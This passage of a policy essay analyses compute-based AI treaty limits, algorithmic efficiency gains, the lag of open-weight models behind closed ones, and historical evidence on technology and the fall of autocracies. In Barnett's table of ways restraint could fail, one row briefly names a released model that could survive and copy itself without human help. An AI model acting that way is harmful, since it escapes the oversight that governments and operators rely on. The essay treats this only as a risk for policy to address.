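The last column of the table shows when 16 H100 chips, the most the draft would leave unmonitored, could train such a model in one year. This assumes the chips run at about 40% of their top speed.

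| Yearly fall in compute needed | Model fits under the 10^24 limit | 16 H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | After 9.8 years | After 13 years |
| 3-fold | After 4.2 years | After 5.6 years |
| 6-fold | After 2.6 years | After 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | After 1.7 years | After 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | After 1.1 years | After 1.5 years |

The threefold rate is the most widely used. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which examined language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, including Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together,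 these rates cut the cost of reaching a given ability to about a quarter each year, so a $100 million training run would cost under $2 million three years later.

The sixfold rate comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used statistics to separate gains due to better software from those due to more compute. An appendix to the full paper also tried a more direct method, looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This method found yearly reductions in compute ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper describes it as quite unreliable.

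*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest rate. For each of several scores on an index of AI benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the least compute used to reach that score fell over time. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold, but individual results ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Critics replied that such a wide range makes the method untrustworthy, and that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Scher's own forecast is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold. One critic agreed that threefold is too low.

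These studies partly disagree because they measure different things. Scher measures how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. This is easier than getting there first because they know the level is possible and can distill from the model that reached it. A new treaty would leave existing models in place, so followers could still catch up with them quickly. But it would slow progress towards models that nobody has built, since there would be nothing to copy.

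At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of only about 1.6-fold a year with the amount of data and model size fixed. But all these rates describe the past, and AI now does some of the research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from an outside investigation of Anthropic that progress there is probably already at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much. If algorithms everywhere improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly rate would become ninefold, and the limit would last 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

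The starting point is also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate of any notable model, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP (Our World in Data, 2026). If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an equally capable model would fit under the limit in 6.2 years. But Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26. Nesov is right that the disclosure leaves this open, but it does make a limit of 10^26 look too high to catch many of the best models.

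### Does a small developer get the same gains?

Many of the best algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique that makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient might improve a run of 10^20 FLOP by only 10%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that, over about a decade, algorithms made large runs thousands of times more efficient but may have made runs of 10^16 FLOP only about 20 times more efficient, less than the gain from better hardware.

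The table therefore probably exaggerates how soon a very small cluster could train a powerful model. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept building larger data centres. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting shortage of compute could lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs. A treaty limit would create such a shortage, and a state that wanted to cheat would be the most likely to look for ways around it.

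Regulators could keep lowering the limit. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years to exclude equally capable models. Sixteen H100s could exceed that lower limit in about three weeks, so inspectors would also have to watch much smaller clusters, including many at universities and ordinary companies. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this.

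### Cheaper training also helps the leader

Better algorithms also benefit countries that already have a lot of compute. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects: more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has (the performance effect). In their illustration, the biggest investor achieves a new capability first. By the time further gains let a developer with a moderate budget achieve it, the biggest investor has a better one.

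The leaders are also buying more compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, while that of a follower with a fixed budget grows only threefold. After two years, the leader has 225 times its original effective compute and the follower has 9 times its own. The follower can build things it couldn't before, but the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's has grown 25-fold.

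Whether this is reassuring depends on the danger. If a government fears losing a war to a rival with better AI, relative ability matters most, and the leading state may stay ahead. If the government fears that someone will use AI to design a pathogen, some absolute level of ability may be enough, even if a better model exists elsewhere. Defences could raise that level, but only if somebody builds them in time.

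### How far behind are the followers?

In data for January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match Kimi K2.5 under a 10^24 FLOP limit in about 1.6 years.

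The lag appears longer in some fields. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months.

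Headline figures may understate how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged the model "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

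All the leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, so the lag also roughly measures how far China is behind the United States. It is fairly consistent with the estimates of seven to nine months that Finke and Ahmed give for the American lead. Such a lead would be valuable in a crisis, but it is too short for Washington to rely on instead of an agreement.

For a country that trains no models of its own, the lag is also roughly how long it must wait for a free equivalent of a frontier model. It may not need a data centre to run one, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier. A government under a complete chip embargo could probably obtain a few such cards.

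### When restraint becomes impossible

Barnett asks whether governments that came to want restrictions on advanced AI could still impose them, and describes 15 ways they could lose that ability, in four groups. Barnett works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, and starts from rules like those in their draft.

| Group | What could go wrong | Which of these Barnett calls reversible |
|---|---|---|
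| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; owners defeat the monitoring | Defeated monitoring |
| Training limits | Developers train across many small clusters; algorithms improve; new methods need less training compute; bans on research fail | None |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one, releases its weights, or releases one that can survive and copy itself without human help | None |
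| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; nobody punishes violations; power shifts among states | Company influence, refusal of verification, weak enforcement |

Barnett rates six of the others as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible. Those five are better algorithms, new methods, and everything in the group on dangerous models.

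Refusing verification is one of the few reversible problems, since a government that turns inspectors away this year can let them in next year. But in Barnett's account, refusal can lead directly to things that are much harder to undo, such as the training of a dangerous model. The government might then be unable to restore the earlier situation, even if it sincerely changed its mind or a new government replaced it.

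#### Why running a model is harder to police than training one

Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A cluster of that size could therefore run the largest open-weight models, but the draft agreement would leave it unmonitored, and satellites could not detect it in the basement of an office building.

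Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either, because other states could not be sure that every copy was gone. Developers normally keep many copies during training, spread over different chips and saved at different stages, so even a government that erased every copy it knew of could not prove it had done so. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

A model that could do AI research would make refusing states much harder to constrain. Its owner could use it to find better algorithms, which would lower the compute needed to train the next model. Limits on training would then depend on controlling how people used a model that inspectors might not be able to find.

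Barnett's case is strongest on published model weights. AISI, which is not defending a plan to halt AI, also describes the risk from releasing dangerous models as irreversible. The timing is much less certain. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which abilities a model will have before somebody trains it, and concludes that governments should act early. Governments may reasonably hesitate to accept large costs when nobody can name the deadline. Several of Barnett's proposals are fairly cheap, though, such as recording where chips are and selling small customers access to computing power instead of chips.

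Some conditions favour restraint. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Barnett also cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

### Defences spread too

The same models can protect a country. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

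Recent evidence supports Papadatos's point about speed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so an attacker could use them to find the flaws. Faster updates would help, and so would the months before open-weight models catch up with the best closed models, which AISI regards as time to prepare. But only defenders with access to those closed models can use that time fully, and a country that the leading companies don't serve may get no warning.

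Diffusion may also give more governments a reason to want rules. A country with no advanced AI can easily see a limit as a way for the leading countries to protect their position. Once its own banks and hospitals run on these models, it has more to lose from accidents and attacks, and it can offer information or restraint in return for help. In the repeated game, this raises R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. But each new AI power is also another government that has to agree. Barnett expects this to make a deal between Washington and Beijing less useful, particularly if other countries no longer follow either of them.

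Diffusion mostly weakens the pressure others can put on a small state. Losing access to foreign chips hurts the state less if it can run a good open-weight model on the chips it already has, so its punished payoff P rises. Smaller training runs are also harder to detect, so L grows. The United States was already hard to constrain, and diffusion doesn't much change that. It may slightly weaken Washington's reason to refuse a limit, because racing ahead is worth less if others catch up within months.

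### Which norms can survive diffusion?

Limits on possession look the weakest. A rule that no state may have a certain model fails once the weights are public, and even before that, nobody can verify that a state has deleted its copy. A norm against publishing dangerous weights is more useful, but it can prevent the capability from spreading only if every developer able to make such a model follows it. If American companies followed the norm and one Chinese company didn't, or the reverse, the norm would only delay the spread.

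Limits on training can last longer, especially for the largest runs, which still need enormous sites. Governments should probably expect a limit set at a fixed number of operations to work for two to four years at most, and for less if AI keeps speeding up research. To keep it effective for longer, they would have to lower the threshold, inspect more closely or restrict research, and a reluctant state would have to accept more than the original rule required.

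Limits on use depend much less on scarcity. A rule that humans must approve a nuclear launch, or that states must not use AI to attack hospitals, applies equally whether three countries have the technology or a hundred. Diffusion does make some violations harder to punish, because when many states and criminal groups can run the same hacking model, its use in an attack does not identify the attacker. Even before the technology spread, it was difficult for outsiders to tell whether an officer had really approved a strike.

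Incident reporting may become more valuable as AI spreads. If fifty countries run the same open-weight model, a fault one of them discovers matters to the other forty-nine, and none of them has to give up the model for it to be reported. Barnett accepts that rules based on reporting need less comprehensive monitoring of training runs. A state that refuses to report can hide its own accidents while learning from everyone else's, but the reports are still useful to the other states.

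## Did technology bring down the Soviet bloc?

The spread of technology mostly helps a state that ignores shared AI safety norms withstand pressure from abroad. The hope that technology will weaken its rulers at home draws heavily on one case, the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 and of the Soviet Union in 1991. The National Interest's *Quantum Leap* makes a strong version of the claim, arguing that the Soviet collapse came about "largely as a result of the information revolution", which it traces to quantum mechanics.

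People who claim that technology brought down the Soviet bloc often conflate two mechanisms. In one, the bloc fell behind because a closed economy couldn't keep pace in microelectronics and therefore in arms. In the other, foreign broadcasts, photocopiers and television broke the ruling parties' monopoly on news. These need separate evidence because either can happen without the other.

### Falling behind

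Soviet growth began to slow in 1960, and the slowdown worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, according to *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000). The CIA, which probably overestimated Soviet output, thought it had peaked at 57% of American output in 1970. An economy that starts at 57% of its rival's output and grows one point a year more slowly falls to about 52% in ten years.

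The Soviet economy was weaker than its growth rate implied. Defence took 15 to 20% of national income. The Soviet Union gave its Eastern European allies subsidized energy and loans, and in return received goods that were hard to sell anywhere else. Soviet products also wore out quickly, so an economy that grew by 3% on paper might be doing little more than replacing them.

The gap in computing was far wider. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made about 8.7 million, or 170 for every Soviet one. Years earlier, Soviet officers still trusted their current weapons but feared the next generation of American conventional arms, which would make full use of microelectronics. Some senior officers wanted a crash programme like the one that had produced Soviet thermonuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s. The economy had been growing very fast then, but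 by the 1980s it had few resources to spare.

Brooks and Wohlforth's most original argument explains why the Soviet Union's perennial lag in technology became acute in those years. The Soviet Union had usually responded by moving resources from consumers to whatever industry was behind. From the late 1970s, Western and Japanese companies began to share the cost of research and spread production across many countries. One study of information technology and biotechnology counted an average of 6.5 new agreements between companies a year in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87. The Soviet Union took no part in this and had to make nearly all its components within the bloc. Developing technology alone had become much more expensive than it was in the 1950s.

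#### What the export controls added

The West also withheld technology. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members would not freely sell to communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws. Some goods still got through. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers.

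CoCom probably widened the technology gap without being its main cause. The Soviet government itself kept out foreign investment from the 1920s until 1987, and it made poor use of the technology it did obtain. Vladimir Putin, then a KGB officer, later recalled that agents abroad grew frustrated because Soviet industry couldn't absorb what they stole. It would probably have struggled with legally purchased technology too.

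The controls had a clearer effect on diplomacy. Soviet leaders understood that the West would not relax them unless Soviet foreign policy became less threatening, and Gorbachev used the prospect of Western technology to win over sceptics. In December 1987 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, told the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, that the Soviet Union had accepted "such a lopsided deal" on intermediate-range missiles because it could not remain isolated.

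For anyone who wants to constrain a non-compliant state, the most useful part of the Soviet case may be that the government that accepted the missile treaty and its inspections was still a communist autocracy. It agreed because it wanted to catch up and other states had something to offer. (Washington has made no such offer with its present chip controls on China.) Even then, it complied selectively and went on hiding its biological weapons programme.

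### From retreat to collapse

Brooks and Wohlforth try to explain why the Soviet Union reduced its commitments abroad, and they state that they are not explaining why it collapsed. Much of their best evidence comes from hardliners. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, later agreed that the country had lacked the power to keep opposing the West. But he did not conclude that the Communist Party should give up power, and a government can bring its troops home while remaining a dictatorship.

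Many scholars give more weight to Gorbachev and his advisers, arguing that decline left several courses open and that new ideas about security determined which one Moscow took. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that Gorbachev's main rivals, both the conservatives and the free-market liberals, favoured even deeper cuts in the cost of empire. They also point out that Leonid Brezhnev's government had already ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81 as beyond Soviet means. This is a good reply on foreign policy, but it does much less to explain why Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed partly competitive elections in 1989, since a shortage of microchips did not require him to do either.

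#### Debt, oil and nationalism

Gorbachev's first economic plan worsened the state's finances because it included higher military spending, which was supposed to be paid for by faster growth that never came. The budget deficit rose from 2.4% of national income in 1986 to 8.8% in 1988 and 14% in 1990. The government's internal debt grew from 20% of national income to 55% over the same four years. Yet the CIA estimated that the economy was still growing in 1989, though slowly. The long technological decline gave Gorbachev a reason to attempt reform, but the way he carried it out contributed a lot to the financial crisis.

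Oil and gas earned most of the Soviet Union's hard currency, and the world oil price fell by more than half in 1986. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after 1991, traced the Soviet collapse to Saudi Arabia's decision in September 1985 to pump more oil. With higher prices, Moscow could have kept importing grain and machinery, perhaps for many years. But the regimes of other oil exporters survived the same slump, so cheap oil seems to explain the timing of the Soviet crisis better than why it was fatal.

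Nationalism matters most in explaining why the state broke up. The Soviet Union consisted of 15 republics, and once Gorbachev allowed open politics, independence movements grew quickly in several of them, starting with the Baltic republics. In December 1991, more than 90% of voters in Ukraine backed independence. A lag in computing can't explain why the country split along the borders of its republics. Without those borders and the independence movements, the Communist Party might still have lost power, but a single state might have survived.

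#### Did missile defence force the collapse?

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. Its admirers say it threatened the Soviet Union with a race it could not afford. Gorbachev took it seriously. In October 1986, a week before meeting Reagan in Reykjavik, he warned the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". The talks failed largely over his demand that the Americans confine the programme to the laboratory.

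The timing doesn't fit the larger claim very well. Soviet growth had worsened in the mid-1970s, well before Reagan's speech, and the officers who worried about microelectronics were thinking mainly of conventional weapons. The Soviet Union never built a comparable missile defence. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the American programme as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he signed the treaty that December while the research continued. Missile defence probably added to the pressure to negotiate, but it is hard to see how a system neither side deployed could have brought down the Soviet state when so much else was going wrong there.

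### Letting information in

The other mechanism is the heart of the dictator's dilemma. Shultz, in *Address by Secretary of State Shultz*, told an American audience in the 1980s that the country's adversaries faced "an inescapable dilemma". They could see a post-industrial age coming, and saw that the West was ready for it, but to share in it they would have to open up. In another speech Shultz called information "our new international standard", because countries' fortunes now rose and fell with how well it circulated. (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, discuss a different problem with the same name, in which repression makes an autocrat less secure by hiding discontent.)

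Soviet officials plainly believed that information was dangerous. They kept office photocopiers locked up and jammed foreign radio stations for decades. But their fear is weak evidence of the effect information actually had.

Christopher Kedzie tried to test the idea in 1997 by comparing countries. The study's abstract, quoted in *The Emergent Dictator's Dilemma* (2001), reports "a strong correlation" between networked communications and democracy. There are at least three ways this correlation could arise even if computer networks didn't cause democracy. Rich countries tend to have both. Democracies are more willing to let people connect. Several Eastern European countries became democracies before they got their networks, so a comparison from the mid-1990s would wrongly count them as support for the theory. A better test would compare places that are alike in almost everything except what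 people could see or hear from abroad.

### The valley without West German television

East Germany provided such a test by accident. Most East Germans could watch West German television with an ordinary aerial, and by the 1980s about 85 to 90% did so regularly. The Dresden district in the south-east, nicknamed the "valley of the clueless", was too far from the transmitters, and hills blocked the signal.

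Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this gap to study support for the regime. Their data come from a once-secret survey that an East German youth research institute ran between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. It covered 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and dropped them into a sealed urn, and many criticized the regime. Fear probably still softened some answers, but that would bias the comparison only if the level of fear in Dresden differed from that elsewhere.

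Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime might have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. Of those who answered the question, about 98% outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, against 32% in Dresden. In its simplest form their estimate is:

**effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) / (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)**

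If support were 0.10 points higher outside Dresden, for example, the effect would be 0.10 / 0.66, or about 0.15 points. The division is needed because living outside Dresden changed the behaviour of only about two-thirds of people. The result applies to those who watched if they could get a signal and otherwise didn't.

The table gives the estimates adjusted for age, sex, education, income and several other characteristics. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

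| What the survey asked | Scale | Effect of watching West German television | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | 1–4 | +0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Feels closely attached to East Germany | 1–4 | +0.26 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Political power is exercised in line with own views | 1–4 | +0.19 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Satisfied with leisure options | 1–5 | +0.40 | 0.19 to 0.62 |
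| Feels attached to West Germany | 1–5 | −0.17 | −0.39 to 0.05 |

Watching Western television made young East Germans more supportive of their government, which is the opposite of what the dictator's dilemma predicts. Kern and Hainmueller think people watched mainly for entertainment. Life in East Germany offered few ways to spend an evening, and a few hours of Western programmes made it more bearable. The large effect on viewers' satisfaction with their leisure fits this explanation. News about unemployment and crime may also have put viewers off the West, but the evidence for that is weaker.

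#### Was Dresden different in some other way?

The method fails if something else about Dresden made its people unhappy. Kern and Hainmueller checked 24 social and economic characteristics, from housing space to air pollution, and found nothing unusual. Dresden had voted much like other districts in the fairly free elections of 1946, before television arrived. Few people could have moved away to get a better signal, because housing was so scarce that East Germans moved to another county about once in a lifetime.

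The main weakness is that nearly everyone in the survey without a signal lived in one district, Dresden. If Dresden differed in some way that nobody measured, a larger sample from the same places would not fix the problem, and the true ranges are probably wider than those in the table. A 1984 survey gave reassuringly similar results, including when Kern and Hainmueller replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception.

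Applications to leave the country support the same conclusion. Applicants risked losing their jobs, so applying was a more serious sign of discontent than an answer on a questionnaire. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, the highest rate of the eight districts. East Berlin came second with 11.8 despite excellent reception, so reception alone clearly didn't determine the rate. A comparison within the Dresden district is more convincing. From 1985 to 1988, its counties with no signal averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year, while those with at least partial reception averaged 2.8.

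The East German authorities eventually reached a similar conclusion. In the 1960s, party youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west. By the 1980s, local officials were pleading with the government to leave illegal satellite dishes alone. Officials in the town of Weissenberg reported that after a dish went up, residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. They wanted to keep the dish, so they had good reason to exaggerate, but the Politburo lifted most restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

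### Did television spread the protests of 1989?

People can complain less and still revolt when they get the chance, so support for the regime only partly explains whether they revolt. Many theories of revolution hold that people join a protest once they learn that others are protesting safely. West German television showed the East German demonstrations every evening, while East German television at first ignored them.

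Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, matched East German counties that had no West German television signal with similar counties that had one. Protest spread no faster in the counties with the signal. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) notes that the matched counties might still have differed in other ways, though it identifies no such difference.

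In a larger study, *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015) later estimated the signal in each county from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. They combined this with 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, drawn largely from police and secret police records, which are more complete than newspaper reports. They also accounted for more than 20 differences between counties. In Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), they explain that access to West German television made no detectable difference to protest before or after the Berlin Wall fell.

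Grdešić's *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990* followed events over time and reached a different result. In the first phase of the revolution, more West German coverage went with more protest. Both findings can be right. If someone in Leipzig saw a demonstration on television and told a cousin in Dresden, or if people in Dresden heard the same news on Western radio, television could have encouraged protest everywhere and a comparison of counties would show no effect. But a study over time can overstate television's effect, because reporters go where protests are already growing.

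A comparison of counties would also miss the effect of a broadcast that mattered to the whole country. On 9 November 1989 an East German official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told a press conference that new travel rules took effect at once. West German news programmes reported that the border was open, crowds in East Berlin went to see for themselves, and the guards let them through. Television probably brought down the Wall several weeks or months earlier than it would otherwise have fallen, but mass protests had already forced out the East German leader, Erich Honecker.

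Other explanations of the protests don't depend on television. When trains carrying East German refugees from Prague to the West passed through Dresden in early October, thousands of people in the "valley of the clueless" fought the police around the station. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, argue that jailing dissidents in the 1980s helped the opposition to organize. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, found no sign that broadcasts from an American-run radio station in Berlin spread the earlier uprising of June 1953, although historians have long attributed the uprising to the station. Social ties seem to have done more than the broadcasts to spread it.

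Timing is also a problem for the technology explanation. The introduction to Buhl (2012) points out that East Germans had Western news from the early 1970s but did not move decisively against the regime until late 1989. The main changes by then were in Moscow and Budapest. Hungary had opened its border with Austria, and Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the East German government.

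### The regimes that survived

If falling behind or letting information in were enough to end a communist regime, more of them should have fallen.

| State | Foreign technology and information | Economy around 1990 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Little foreign investment; censorship relaxed from 1986 | Stagnation, then decline | Regime collapsed and state broke up in 1991 |
| East Germany | Western television in most homes | Stagnation and debt | Regime collapsed in 1989–90 |
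| Romania | Very closed; owners had to register typewriters with the police | Severe shortages | Regime collapsed in December 1989 |
| China | Open to foreign investment since 1979; politics censored | Rapid long-term growth | Regime survived |
| Cuba | Mostly closed; jammed American broadcasts | Lost about a third of its output by 1993 | Regime survived |
| North Korea | Almost completely closed | Decline, then famine | Regime survived |

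Cuba and North Korea fell much further behind than the Soviet Union did, yet both regimes survived. Cuba went through one of the worst peacetime slumps of the century when Soviet aid stopped, and North Korea's famine in the 1990s probably killed several hundred thousand people or more. Poverty and backwardness limit what a government can do abroad and may make life very unpleasant for its people, but rulers can tolerate a lot of both. Shutting out information didn't guarantee survival either, since Romania's regime did this and still fell.

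Leaders' willingness to use force, and soldiers' willingness to obey, seems to explain more than technology does about which regimes survived. China's leaders sent the army against the protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and most units followed orders. The Romanian government also ordered its forces to fire, but the army changed sides within days. East Germany's leaders had relied on Soviet troops since 1953, and in 1989 those troops stayed in their barracks. Six countries are too few to prove much, and they differ in many other ways, but it would be difficult to tell which regimes survived by looking only at their computers or televisions.

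China is the hardest case for the dictator's dilemma to explain, because it took in foreign investment and technology on a huge scale and the Communist Party kept control. In Brooks and Wohlforth's terms, it joined the global production that the Soviet Union had missed. Kern and Hainmueller describe its later approach to the internet as "access and control", in which the government welcomes commerce and entertainment but censors politics. East Germany's experience suggests that the entertainment may help the party keep control as much as the censorship does.

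## Have phones and social media brought down autocrats since 1991?

East Germans could watch Western television but couldn't use it to talk to one another. People can do that with phones and social media, so the uprisings since 1991 are a better test of whether citizens' access to communication technology can bring down an autocracy. After crowds forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, many commentators credited Facebook, and "liberation technology" became a popular phrase.

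Protesters rarely bring down a regime just by gathering. Usually several things have to happen in turn:

- People learn about something that angers them, such as a stolen election.
- They find out that many others are angry too.
- They agree on a time and place to protest.
- Enough of them turn up despite the danger.
- Soldiers and police refuse to shoot.

Even then, the regime may survive if its generals replace the ruler and carry on much as before.

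The chance that a regime falls is roughly the chance of a very large protest multiplied by the chance that the security forces let it succeed, because both have to happen. Suppose a country has a 10% chance each year of a protest large enough to threaten the government, and the security forces would give way in 20% of such cases. The regime then has a 2% chance of falling each year. If phones double the chance of a large protest to 20%, the regime's risk rises to 4%. But if the government also builds a more loyal police force, and the chance that it gives way drops to 10%, the risk returns to 2% even though large protests are twice as likely as before.

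### Do people learn more, and do they care?

Mobile internet seems to make people think worse of their governments. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) used Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. 3G networks were the first that let people browse the web freely and share videos on a phone, and they reached some regions of a country years before others. In an average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51%. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by about six points.

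Confidence in government didn't fall in these regions in the years before 3G arrived, which suggests that the decline wasn't already under way. 3G also didn't change people's opinion of the local police, whom they can judge without going online.

Guriev and colleagues found this effect only in countries that did not censor the internet. Among these countries, it was stronger where the government controlled newspapers and television, because people there had fewer other sources of independent news. An autocrat who censors the press but not the internet therefore has the most to lose, while one who censors both may lose nothing. A decade of 3G expansion also hurt elected governments in Europe, lowering ruling parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region and helping populist parties.

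Even when people can get past censorship, they may not want to. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students 18 months of free access to tools for reaching blocked websites and recorded which foreign sites they visited. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. Price was probably not the main obstacle before the experiment, since such tools cost at most about $25 a month and some were free.

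Chen and Yang also offered some students small rewards for visiting Western news sites over four months. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. They learned more about events that China censors, became more sceptical of the government and were more likely to want its institutions to change. Chen and Yang found no increase in direct opposition such as protest, but more of the students planned to leave for graduate school abroad.

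Beijing undergraduates have good careers to lose, and some may have hidden an interest in protest from the researchers. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that free satellite internet would be enough to turn people against an autocracy. More hopefully, it also found that interest can grow. Students passed on some of what they read, and a roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event. Chen and Yang calculate that if all students received the same encouragement as well as free access, the information would reach the whole student population.

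### Getting people onto the street

Phones more clearly help angry people protest together. *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei's summary of their research in Microeconomic Insights, examines the spread of basic mobile phones, which could do little more than call and text, across Africa from 1998 to 2012. When economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. The range reflects different ways of counting protests. In good economic times, coverage made no difference to protests.

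Cities tend to get phone networks early and also host more protests, so simply comparing places with and without coverage would mislead. Manacorda and Tesei therefore used differences in how often lightning strikes. Power surges during storms damage phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly where lightning was frequent. Lightning had no relationship with protest before phones arrived, which suggests that it affected protest only by slowing their spread. Reporters might also hear about more protests where people have phones, which would inflate the count, but surveys that asked Africans about their own participation gave similar results. Manacorda and Tesei attribute about half of the effect to better information and half to easier coordination.

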